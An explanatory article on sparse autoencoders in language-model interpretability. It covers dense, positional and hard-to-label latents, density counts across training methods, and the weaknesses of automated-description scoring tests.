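# Dense, positional and hard-to-label latents in sparse autoencoders

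## What sparse autoencoders do, and which latents are in question

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. These entries are called latents. Many latents have an obvious subject. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others are harder to interpret. Some are active on a tenth or more of the text a model processes, some follow a word's position in its sentence or line, and some switch on and off in a pattern nobody has managed to describe.

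These odd latents may correspond to variables that the language model computes and uses, or they may be by-products of how the SAE learned its dictionary. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes these two possibilities as interesting behaviour in the network and a distortion that the SAE imposes. Which explanation is correct determines how far researchers can treat a dictionary as an inventory of what the model represents.

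### Tokens, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. An SAE usually works on the residual stream at one chosen layer, after the earlier layers have produced the vector and before the later layers turn it into a prediction of the next token.

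Single units inside a network often have no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The field's working assumption is that information lies in directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers in the vector. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If gender and royalty each have a direction, the vector for a word is roughly a weighted sum of such directions.

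A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. If the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. Networks may use this to store more variables than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because activating one variable slightly changes the values read for others whose directions are not at right angles to its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks with artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition*, though other researchers had already suggested the idea. They trained one network to store five variables in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored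 four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case of superposition in full. Two variables, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first is on, and a negative $h$ means the second is on. This rule fails only when both are on at once and cancel. If each is on independently with probability $p$, the rule recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each variable's variance. That is 99 per cent at $p = 0.01$, 89 per cent at $p = 0.1$, 57 per cent at $p = 0.3$ and nothing at $p = 0.5$. Superposition therefore preserves most of the variance of rare variables but loses much of it for common ones. The sparsity assumption behind SAEs comes from this picture, and a latent that fires on a third of all tokens fits it badly.

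### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer list $f$ of $M$ latent values, most of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one latent's encoder direction. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, gives a raw score, and the activation function $\sigma$ decides which scores survive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower the loss

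$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on activity and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Nothing in this loss refers to meaning, or to what the language model does with $x$ in later layers. Any match between a latent and a concept is something researchers hope for and then have to check.

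Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents, and Templeton and colleagues used up to about 34 million. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Some of the remaining variance may come from structure that no latent covers.

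In a toy example, the activation is $x = (-2,\ 0.3)$ and the dictionary holds three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the same for encoder and decoder, with all biases at zero. The raw scores are $-2$, $2$ and $0.3$. ReLU, the simplest activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves $0$, $2$ and $0.3$. The decoder then computes $2 \times (-1, 0) + 0.3 \times (0, 1) = (-2,\ 0.3)$, which reconstructs $x$ exactly from two active latents. The first two latents point in opposite directions, so with zero biases they can never fire together.

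### Four activation functions

The original recipe combines ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. The penalty therefore depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. With $\lambda = 1$, the perfect reconstruction above has a loss of $0 + 2.3 = 2.3$. Lowering every encoder bias to $-0.5$ gives latent values of $0$, $1.5$ and $0$, a squared error of $0.34$ and a total loss of $1.84$. Training therefore favors the worse reconstruction, in which the strong latent's value is too low. This effect is called shrinkage.

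TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, because $k$ fixes the number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAEs with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$. Scores above the threshold pass unchanged, and scores below it become zero. The paper's penalty counts active latents regardless of how strongly they activate, so it does not cause shrinkage.

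In SAEs, all three functions normally produce values of zero or more. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this is a mistake because many variables have two sides. For example, one direction might separate male from female, with the sign of the coefficient showing which. A non-negative SAE needs two latents for such a variable, one for each side. Their AbsTopK (absolute TopK) keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values. It is unsettled whether this improves reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues report that it does at most sparsity levels across four language models, while *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse reconstruction than TopK on the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2.

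The table shows each function's output for the toy activation $(-2,\ 0.3)$. The AbsTopK dictionary omits the second latent because the first can represent the same thing with a negative value.

| Activation function | Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, biases 0 | 0, 2, 0.3 | (−2, 0.3) | 0 |
| ReLU, biases −0.5 | 0, 1.5, 0 | (−1.5, 0) | 0.34 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 0, 2, 0 | (−2, 0) | 0.09 |
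| JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.5$ | 0, 2, 0 | (−2, 0) | 0.09 |
| AbsTopK, $k = 1$ | −2, (removed), 0 | (−2, 0) | 0.09 |

### Density, opposite pairs and descriptions

L0 measures a dictionary's sparsity as the average number of latents active on a token. A latent's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active. The densities of all the latents add up to L0, so the mean density is L0 divided by the number of latents. The smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 1,048,576 latents, with fewer than 300 active per token, so its mean density was below 0.03 per cent. A latent with a density of 10 per cent would be active at least 350 times as often as the average one.

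Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense when it activates on more than 10 per cent of tokens. This threshold is a convention, and they use 20 or 30 per cent for some measurements. Dense latents are few (under 0.06 per cent of a 131,000-latent dictionary in the JumpReLU work), but each takes part in a large share of reconstructions.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Two latents whose directions have a cosine similarity close to −1 form an antipodal pair, like the first two latents of the toy dictionary. Sun and colleagues measure how nearly latent $i$ has such a partner with the score

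$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\!\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big) \cdot \cos\!\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)$$

Two values near −1 multiply to nearly +1, so a high score indicates that a latent has an opposite. A latent with a near-duplicate would score as high, but no duplicates were observed. Most of the latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9.

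In the toy models above, a network represented two separate rare variables as opposite directions to save space. An antipodal pair in an SAE may instead be a single variable that takes both positive and negative values, split across two latents because latents cannot be negative. The geometry alone cannot distinguish these cases. High density counts against the space-saving explanation for independent variables, though, because recovery fails quickly as $p$ grows.

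No one can inspect millions of latents by hand, so much of the labelling relies on automated interpretation. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A second step scores how well that description predicts the latent's activity on other text. These scores are fallible, and a description that is much too broad can still score well.

### Dense, positional and unlabelled latents

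Three properties of latents have drawn suspicion and are easily confused. A latent may be dense. It may be a position latent, whose activity tracks the token's place in the context, paragraph, sentence or line. Or it may be unlabelled, meaning that no tested description predicts when it fires. A latent can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Dense latents can be easy to label. In the last layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a latent with a density of 16 per cent that affects the model's next-token prediction. Of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R. A latent for tokens beginning with "br" in the same dictionary is just as easy to label, but has a density of 0.6 per cent.

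Rare latents can be hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The order of the names is a simple yes-or-no property, but researchers working with an SAE found it spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts that had little overlap with the others and no evident theme.

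Position latents are often dense because every token has a position, but they can also be sparse. A latent that fired only on the third token of each 1,024-token context would have a density of about 0.1 per cent and would be easy to describe. Shi and colleagues also cite a counting task in which the model represents a quantity along a curve and the latents divide that curve into segments, so each latent covers only part of the range.

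Some latents are both dense and unlabelled. Sun and colleagues describe dense latents in the late layers of Gemma 2 2B that mostly promote tokens the model barely learned in training, and whose activity on tokens is hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they studied.

### Five readings of a strange latent

The word "real" needs care because papers often use "feature" both for an entry in a dictionary and for something the language model represents. Shi and colleagues call the dictionary entry a latent, because the method still has to show that the two are the same. Here, "variable" means something the language model itself represents. Being able to predict a property from the activations is weak evidence that it is such a variable, because the model may never use it. Finding the right direction also does not establish what later layers do with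 it. Changing the variable inside the model and seeing the expected change in output is stronger evidence, and an account that predicts the results of new interventions is stronger still.

There are five main ways to read a latent that looks strange:

- It matches a real variable with an ordinary name that people have missed. The R latent shows how this can happen. It concerns the next token, so a list of the tokens on which it fires could look like noise.
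- It matches a real variable for which people have no name. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as human-understandable concepts for this reason. A system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises.
- It is one arbitrary slice of a real subspace. Someone can locate a point on a map by its distances north and east, or equally well by its distances north-east and north-west. When several latents are active together most of the time, reconstruction may likewise work with tilted axes, and Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right space without lining up with the model's own variables.
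- It is a blend of unrelated sparse variables. Twenty independent variables, each present on 1 per cent of tokens, would together switch on a single latent about 18 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are of this kind and say that telling them apart from truly dense variables remains an open problem.
- It is a training artifact, a product of the SAE's objective, architecture or optimisation. Shi and colleagues give a clean demonstration with artificial data that contained exactly two clusters. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

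More than one of these can be true of the same latent. A language model might well represent, along a single line in its residual stream, a dense variable that can be positive or negative, while the dictionary splits it into two latents only because latent activations can't be negative. An experiment can then confirm that the line exists without explaining why there are two latents. An experiment that removes the pair from the dictionary also doesn't cast doubt on the line.

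## Counts and hand inspection of dense latents in trained dictionaries

The simplest way to study dense latents is to sort a dictionary's latents by activation density and read the passages that activate the densest few. Gao and colleagues did this for TopK autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through the model. The autoencoders differed in size and other training choices, but the same latents kept appearing among the densest.

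### Recurring latents in GPT-2 small

The two densest latents were always tied to position. One was active on about 40 per cent of tokens and fired more strongly later in the context. The other was active on about 35 per cent and fired more strongly towards the start, though not on the first token. The third-densest latent, active on about 30 per cent, reached large values only on the first token, where they clustered between 14.6 and 14.8. Another recurring latent, active on about 20 per cent, peaked on repetitive text such as series of dates, chapter numbers and chess moves.

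The label "first token" describes only a small share of the third latent's activations. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so first tokens make up 1.6 per cent of the text. A latent active on 30 per cent of tokens must therefore have about 19 of every 20 activations on other tokens. Those activations are much weaker, and Gao and colleagues could see no pattern in them. They suspected interference, in which the vectors for later tokens happen to point slightly along the first-token direction. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's residual stream vector is more than ten times as long as the others, which earlier research links to a resting state for the model's attention mechanism. The latent may thus follow a real variable at high values and mostly noise at low ones, in which case its density mainly measures how often the noise occurs. The repetition latent's strongest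 activations also fit its label, but a random sample of all its activations looks unrelated to repetition.

The ten densest latents often included antipodal pairs. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to belong to such a pair, and the less dense member of a pair always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues guessed that the pairs resulted from failed optimisation, with the denser latent firing where it shouldn't and its opposite cancelling the excess.

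The two latents can cancel only when both are active on the same token. If the pair instead represents the positive and negative sides of one variable, they should be active on different tokens. Gao and colleagues did not report which happens in GPT-2 small. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), later studies of antipodal pairs found that the two latents fire on different tokens, which is hard to reconcile with cancellation, at least in the dictionaries those studies examined.

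### Ten dense features in a transcoder

In "Interpretable dense features", a note in the same issue of *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Josh Batson inspected the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million. They had often assumed that very dense features were noise or background activity, and wanted to check. The dictionary belongs to a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, will add at that layer and later ones.

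Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten. The densest feature responds to content words. Others respond to newlines, to commas, to places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and to possible ends of sentences or clauses. Their high density is unsurprising because almost any text involves grammar and layout. These interpretations are the researchers' best attempts after inspecting the features, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole collection like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

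Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so a dictionary with 30 million entries should have plenty of room to split "comma" into commas in lists, commas in dates and so on. Some features stayed broad anyway, which led Chen and Batson to suspect that all ten have an interpretable role, including the four whose role they could not identify. But a feature could also stay broad because splitting it would not improve the training loss.

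Chen and Batson found no antipodal pairs. The features for content words, newlines and commas have similarities of about 0.5 to one another. The two features closest to opposite in meaning, "unlikely to end a sentence" and "possible end of a sentence or clause", have a similarity of only −0.14. They point out that there was no reason to expect pairs here. Two opposite SAE latents can describe one line in the residual stream, whereas two opposite transcoder features would have to make opposite changes to the model's later activity. The absence of pairs therefore doesn't settle whether SAE pairs come from the language model, but it does show that the dense features found depend on the kind of dictionary. Only the content-word feature clearly resembled any of the dense SAE latents in an earlier study led by Xiaoqing Sun.

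### How density varies with the training method

Ten latents can be read by hand, but comparing training methods requires counts over whole dictionaries. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs, they made such a comparison with TopK and Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its value. The team trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B and measured latent densities over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

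Which method produced more dense latents depended on the density threshold. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more latents above 10 per cent density than Gated ones, although the share fell close to zero in the sparsest dictionaries. At a threshold of 1 per cent, Gated dictionaries had about as many dense latents as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more among the less sparse dictionaries.

The difference at 10 per cent is informative because Gated and JumpReLU SAEs are so similar. A Gated SAE whose two calculations share their weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, but the two types use different training losses. Gated SAEs train with a version of the L1 penalty, which penalises latents relatively heavily if they fire both often and strongly. This could explain the gap, though the comparison did not test it.

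Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a modified loss could reduce the number of very dense latents, but warned that this might lose JumpReLU's reconstruction advantage, because Gated SAEs may already be close to the best that a dictionary without such latents can achieve. If so, the dense latents carry information about the activations that sparser latents cannot carry as efficiently.

In a much larger survey, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs. In the median dictionary, 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of latents fire on over 90 per cent of tokens, depending on the SAE family, which is three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,384. These latents cannot belong to pairs in which only one latent fires at a time and both fire equally often, because each latent in such a pair can fire on at most 50 per cent of tokens.

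The most extreme case was a JumpReLU SAE for the language model Pythia, in which 10.18 per cent of latents fire on more than 90 per cent of tokens. Those latents alone put its L0 above 9 per cent of the dictionary size, which is at least 375 active latents on an average token even if the dictionary has only 4,096 latents, the smallest size in that family. The high density is probably due more to a badly set sparsity penalty than to Pythia itself.

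The table gives Zhang and Wang's medians for six architectures. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. Matryoshka SAEs consist of nested dictionaries, the smallest of which is trained to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

| Architecture | Median L0 | L0 as a share of the activation's dimensions | Density of the densest latent |
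|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 49 | 5% | 74.9% |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 5% | 99.6% |
| TopK | 100 | 7% | 59.7% |
| ReLU | 354 | 33% | 99.0% |
| JumpReLU | 682 | 53% | 99.8% |
| Gated | 1,383 | 127% | 99.9% |

Gated SAEs do worst in this survey, although they had the fewest latents above 10 per cent in the Gemma 2 9B comparison. The survey result concerns the single densest latent, whereas the Gemma comparison counts all latents above a threshold. The dictionaries also differ greatly in sparsity. Those in the Gemma comparison all had an L0 below 100, while the median Gated SAE in the survey activates more latents per token than the activation vector has dimensions. Zhang and Wang attribute this to training settings borrowed from other language models, which were a poor fit for the Gated and JumpReLU penalties. Their figures for these two architectures are therefore not good evidence about the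 designs themselves.

Sparsity explains only part of the differences in the table. The Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries have almost the same L0, but the densest latent fires on nearly every token in the Matryoshka dictionary and on three quarters of tokens in the BatchTopK one. Nesting is a likely reason, because the smallest nested dictionary has to cover all text with few latents.

The sparsity budget also constrains density. Because densities add up to L0, a dictionary with an L0 of 50 can have at most 500 latents above 10 per cent. Gao and colleagues tried one configuration with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on every token. Its mean density was therefore 25 per cent, so the average latent had to be dense. They found many dense latents as the number active approached the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, beginning at about 256 and much more clearly at 512. When so many latents can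 be active on each token, a dictionary can do well by learning the directions along which the activations vary most and using them nearly all the time.

The densest latents are few but account for much of a dictionary's activity. In Zhang and Wang's median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supply 7.8 per cent of the total activation on a token, and in some SAEs over 30 per cent. For GPT-2 small, this share rose with sparsity in 17 of 18 combinations of architecture and dictionary size, partly because each remaining latent has a larger share when fewer are active. Even so, allowing fewer active latents can reduce the number of dense ones without making those that remain less important to the reconstruction.

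### Dense latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues counted dense latents at each layer of a single language model, Gemma 2 2B. They used the residual-stream dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. They took the densities from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, and counted latents with densities above 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

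In layers 0 to 4, the counts at the 5 and 10 per cent thresholds jump up and down from one layer to the next. Most of the latents responsible track parts of speech. The counts at 20 and 30 per cent show no such jumps, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the early spikes reflect chance variation in SAE training, which puts some latents just above a threshold and others just below it. From layer 5 to layer 23 the counts are stable at every threshold, and they then rise in the last two layers, just before the model converts its residual stream into scores for the next token.

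Dense latents are few even at their peak in layer 25, the last layer. There, 21 dense latents that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter make up 20 per cent of all dense latents, so the total is about 105, or 0.6 per cent of the dictionary. In the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, at most 0.06 per cent of latents were above the same threshold, but those dictionaries are eight times as large, so this is at most nearly 80 latents. The models and layers differ, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, the percentage of dense latents can be much lower in a larger dictionary even when their number has changed little.

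Sun and colleagues also asked whether the dense latents in different layers span the same subspace. They measured this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen. A median angle near 0 degrees indicates that the subspaces largely overlap, and one near 90 degrees that they have little in common.

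For latents above 20 per cent density, the layers fall into three groups. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ sharply from all earlier ones. The same groups appear at the 10 per cent threshold, with less overlap. Each layer's SAE was trained separately, so the similarity across many layers suggests that the dictionaries are capturing something stable in the residual stream.

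As a control, Sun and colleagues randomly picked 100 non-dense latents from each layer and found median angles near 90 degrees for every pair of layers. This comparison is weak because two random draws of 100 from about 16,000 latents would share fewer than one latent on average, even if the two dictionaries were identical. The control shows that the geometric overlap among dense latents is not due to chance, but it leaves open whether any SAE would assign dense latents to the directions with the most variance, regardless of what the language model uses them for.

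### Why counts leave the cause open

Density depends on the activation cutoff as well as on the variable a latent tracks. If a latent's raw score rises steadily from 0 at the start of a context to 1 at the end, it is active on 40 per cent of tokens with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6 and on 80 per cent with a threshold of 0.2, although the position signal in the language model is the same. TopK has a similar effect, because it keeps a weak score only if that score is among the k highest. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably making their two context-position latents inactive on tokens where they would otherwise have had low values. The densities they measured, 40 and 35 per cent, may therefore understate how much of the text carries the signal.

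A latent that fires on nearly every token acts much like the decoder bias, the constant vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. Sun and colleagues found very dense latents in Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions align with this bias. These latents could be adjusting the constant to suit each token, which would make them partly a product of how the SAE divides up the reconstruction. They could equally be tracking a real quantity that varies along the same direction, and their density would be the same in either case.

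Repetition across training runs does not distinguish between the explanations either. Both a variable in the language model and a bias in the shared training objective would produce similar latents in each dictionary. Sun and colleagues also tracked the number of dense latents while training their own TopK SAEs, and it levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps, so unfinished training is an unlikely cause. An artifact of the objective could be just as stable, because further training only optimizes the dictionary further for that objective.

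A lower count of dense latents under another training method does not show that the missing latents were artifacts. A penalty on frequent activation will suppress a latent whether or not it matches something real, and the dictionary may then spread the same information over many latents that activate less often, or lose it. To tell whether dense latents come from the activations or the training method, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the method fixed, or change the method and check what happens to the information the dense latents carried.

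## Tests of natural-language descriptions, and how they fail

Activation counts identify the dense latents but don't show what they track. Researchers usually use automated interpretation to find that out. Dense latents tend to score badly on its tests. These low scores, which make them look like artifacts, are partly due to flaws in the tests, some of which affect dense latents more than rare ones.

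### From examples to a score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the passages on which it fired most strongly, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. They then assembled 100 test passages, 50 on which the latent fired at varying strengths and 50 drawn at random from those on which it was inactive. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini read the description and predicted whether the latent fired on each passage. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The latents of an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.90.

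Other versions give the judging model a different task:

| Test | Task for the judging model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimate how strongly the latent fires on each token | Correlation with the true values |
| Detection | Say whether a passage contains a token on which the latent fires | Accuracy, or a similar measure |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones on which the latent fires | Accuracy, or a similar measure |
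| Intruder detection | Pick out the one passage in five on which the latent does not fire | Share of correct picks (chance is 20 per cent) |

Studies also differ in which examples they show the describing model. In a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues included passages that activated the latent weakly as well as those that activated it most strongly, plus some that did not activate it. The judging model then estimated the latent's peak activation in each test passage. Their score was the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true peaks, which measures how well two rankings agree.

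### Why density makes the test harder

A latent with a density of 30 per cent fires on 300,000 of every million tokens. The 15 strongest examples are 0.005 per cent of those activations, and they may look nothing like the rest.

In GPT-2 small, for example, only about one in 20 of the first-token latent's activations falls on a first token, but those are by far the strongest. A language model that saw only the top examples would probably write "first token of the text". Suppose a test presents 50 tokens on which the latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't. The description scores 100 per cent if the active tokens are the 50 with the strongest activations, but the same description scores about 53 per cent if they are a random sample, because it fits only two or three of them.

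Tests on whole passages also need passages on which the latent never fires. If a latent with a density of 30 per cent fired independently on each token, it would stay inactive throughout only about one in 1,250 20-token passages. Real activations cluster, so such passages are more common than that, but they are likely to be unusual text. The judging model could then score well by picking out unusual passages, even if the description is poor.

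### Scores that fall with density, and averages that hide it

Smith and colleagues found that scores fell as density rose in dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. This held at every sparsity level they tried. A penalty on frequent firing removed most of the dense latents, but scores still fell with density among the remaining latents.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that predicts protein structures. An early comparison happened to use latents from a high-frequency band, and almost none of them had a clear interpretation. The researchers then switched to less frequent latents. That band may not lie above 10 per cent density, but the episode illustrates how frequent latents can be left out of published interpretability figures.

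Random sampling has much the same effect. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents per dictionary. Even at 0.06 per cent, the highest share of dense latents in the JumpReLU comparison, a random sample of that size has only an 11 per cent chance of including a dense latent.

Smith and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second average, in which each latent counts in proportion to its density. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$ and density $p_i$, and the dictionary has $M$ latents, the two averages are

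$$\bar{s}_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The plain version averages over latents, while the weighted version averages over activations and so better reflects what a researcher sees when looking up which latents are active on an ordinary sentence.

To show how far the two can diverge, they imagine a pathological SAE in which most latents each detect one bigram (a particular pair of adjacent tokens) and a few dense latents do all the real work of reconstruction. Suppose the activation vector has 1,000 dimensions and the dictionary has 100,000 latents. Of these, 99,000 are bigram latents with a score of 0.9. The other 1,000 are active on every token, rebuild the vector between them and score 0.1. The plain average is

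$$\frac{99{,}000 \times 0.9 + 1{,}000 \times 0.1}{100{,}000} = 0.892$$

Each token completes only one bigram, so at most one bigram latent is active at a time, alongside all 1,000 dense ones. The weighted average is therefore at most

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 1{,}000 \times 0.1}{1{,}001} \approx 0.10$$

A dictionary this bad is easy to spot because its L0 is about 1,000, but a milder case is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary of the same size has an L0 of 100, and 20 of its latents have a density of 50 per cent and a score of 0.1, while all the others score 0.9. The 20 dense latents supply a tenth of all activations. They lower the plain average score by 0.0002 and the weighted average by 0.08.

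The choice of average also mattered for the real dictionaries. Plain averages showed no clear pattern across training methods and sparsity levels, but weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all the methods.

Weighting corrects a summary of the whole dictionary, but it cannot show why a particular dense latent scores badly. Smith and colleagues say that frequent latents may represent meaningful directions that nobody has yet managed to interpret.

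### One description for many latents

A description of a latent can be accurate and still fail to distinguish it from other latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of them shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 latents.

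McCann also measured the ambiguity in bits. Identifying one latent among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, and the missing 2.85 bits leave about seven latents to choose from.

Detection scores cannot reveal this problem, because they depend only on the description and on when the latent fires. If two latents fire on the same test passages and have the same description, they get the same score, however different their directions are. McCann proposes, but did not run, a test that would expose the ambiguity. The test would pair the latent with each of the latents whose activations overlap most with its own, find passages on which only one of the two fires, and ask the judging model to tell the passages apart. A description that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5.

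The 82.1 per cent figure probably overstates the problem for a single dictionary. The sample covers two models and many layers, and a large share of the labels concern singular and plural forms. The same label can also be correct for latents in different layers, because the residual stream may carry one variable through all of them. But similar latents are hard to separate in other settings too. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, had trouble distinguishing thematically related latents in Meta's open model Llama 3.1.

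Collision matters most for dense latents that may be arbitrary slices of a real subspace. If the model tracks position along several directions, almost any set of axes for that subspace would yield latents that fit the label "later in the context". The label could then describe the subspace correctly without showing whether the model uses that particular axis.

### Latents that miss matching text

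A latent labelled "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which a latent fired and asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still responded to shortened snippets. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9. Yet 82 of those 1,347 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

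The failures do not seem to come from poorly generated texts. In a blind comparison with real examples, human raters judged 79 per cent of 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the examples, against 83 per cent of texts that had activated one. One known cause of such gaps is absorption, in which a general latent such as "maths" does not fire because a more specific one such as "algebra" fires instead. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

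A latent can miss half of the relevant text and still earn a near-perfect detection score, because the inactive test passages are chosen at random and rarely concern its subject. Denser latents lose this advantage. Suppose two latents each fire on half of the tokens that fit their description, and on no others. If the first description fits one token in 10,000, a random sample of 50 inactive tokens will almost never include one that fits, so the score will almost always be 100 per cent. If the second description fits 40 per cent of tokens, the ones its latent misses make up a quarter of all inactive tokens. The judging model will wrongly mark about 12 of the 50 inactive tokens as active, and the score will be about 88 per cent.

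The second latent is as reliable as the first, but its misses show up in the test. This could explain some of the decline that Smith and colleagues measured. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between sensitivity and frequency (−0.06), which fits this explanation. However, their sample provides little evidence about dense latents, because with about 107 latents active per token, probably no more than about ten of the 10,000 they drew were dense.

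### Good labels from random networks

If descriptions reflect what a network has learned, they should be poor for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 latents per SAE with the fuzzing test. The trained network scored higher in the smallest models, but the scores were similar in the larger ones.

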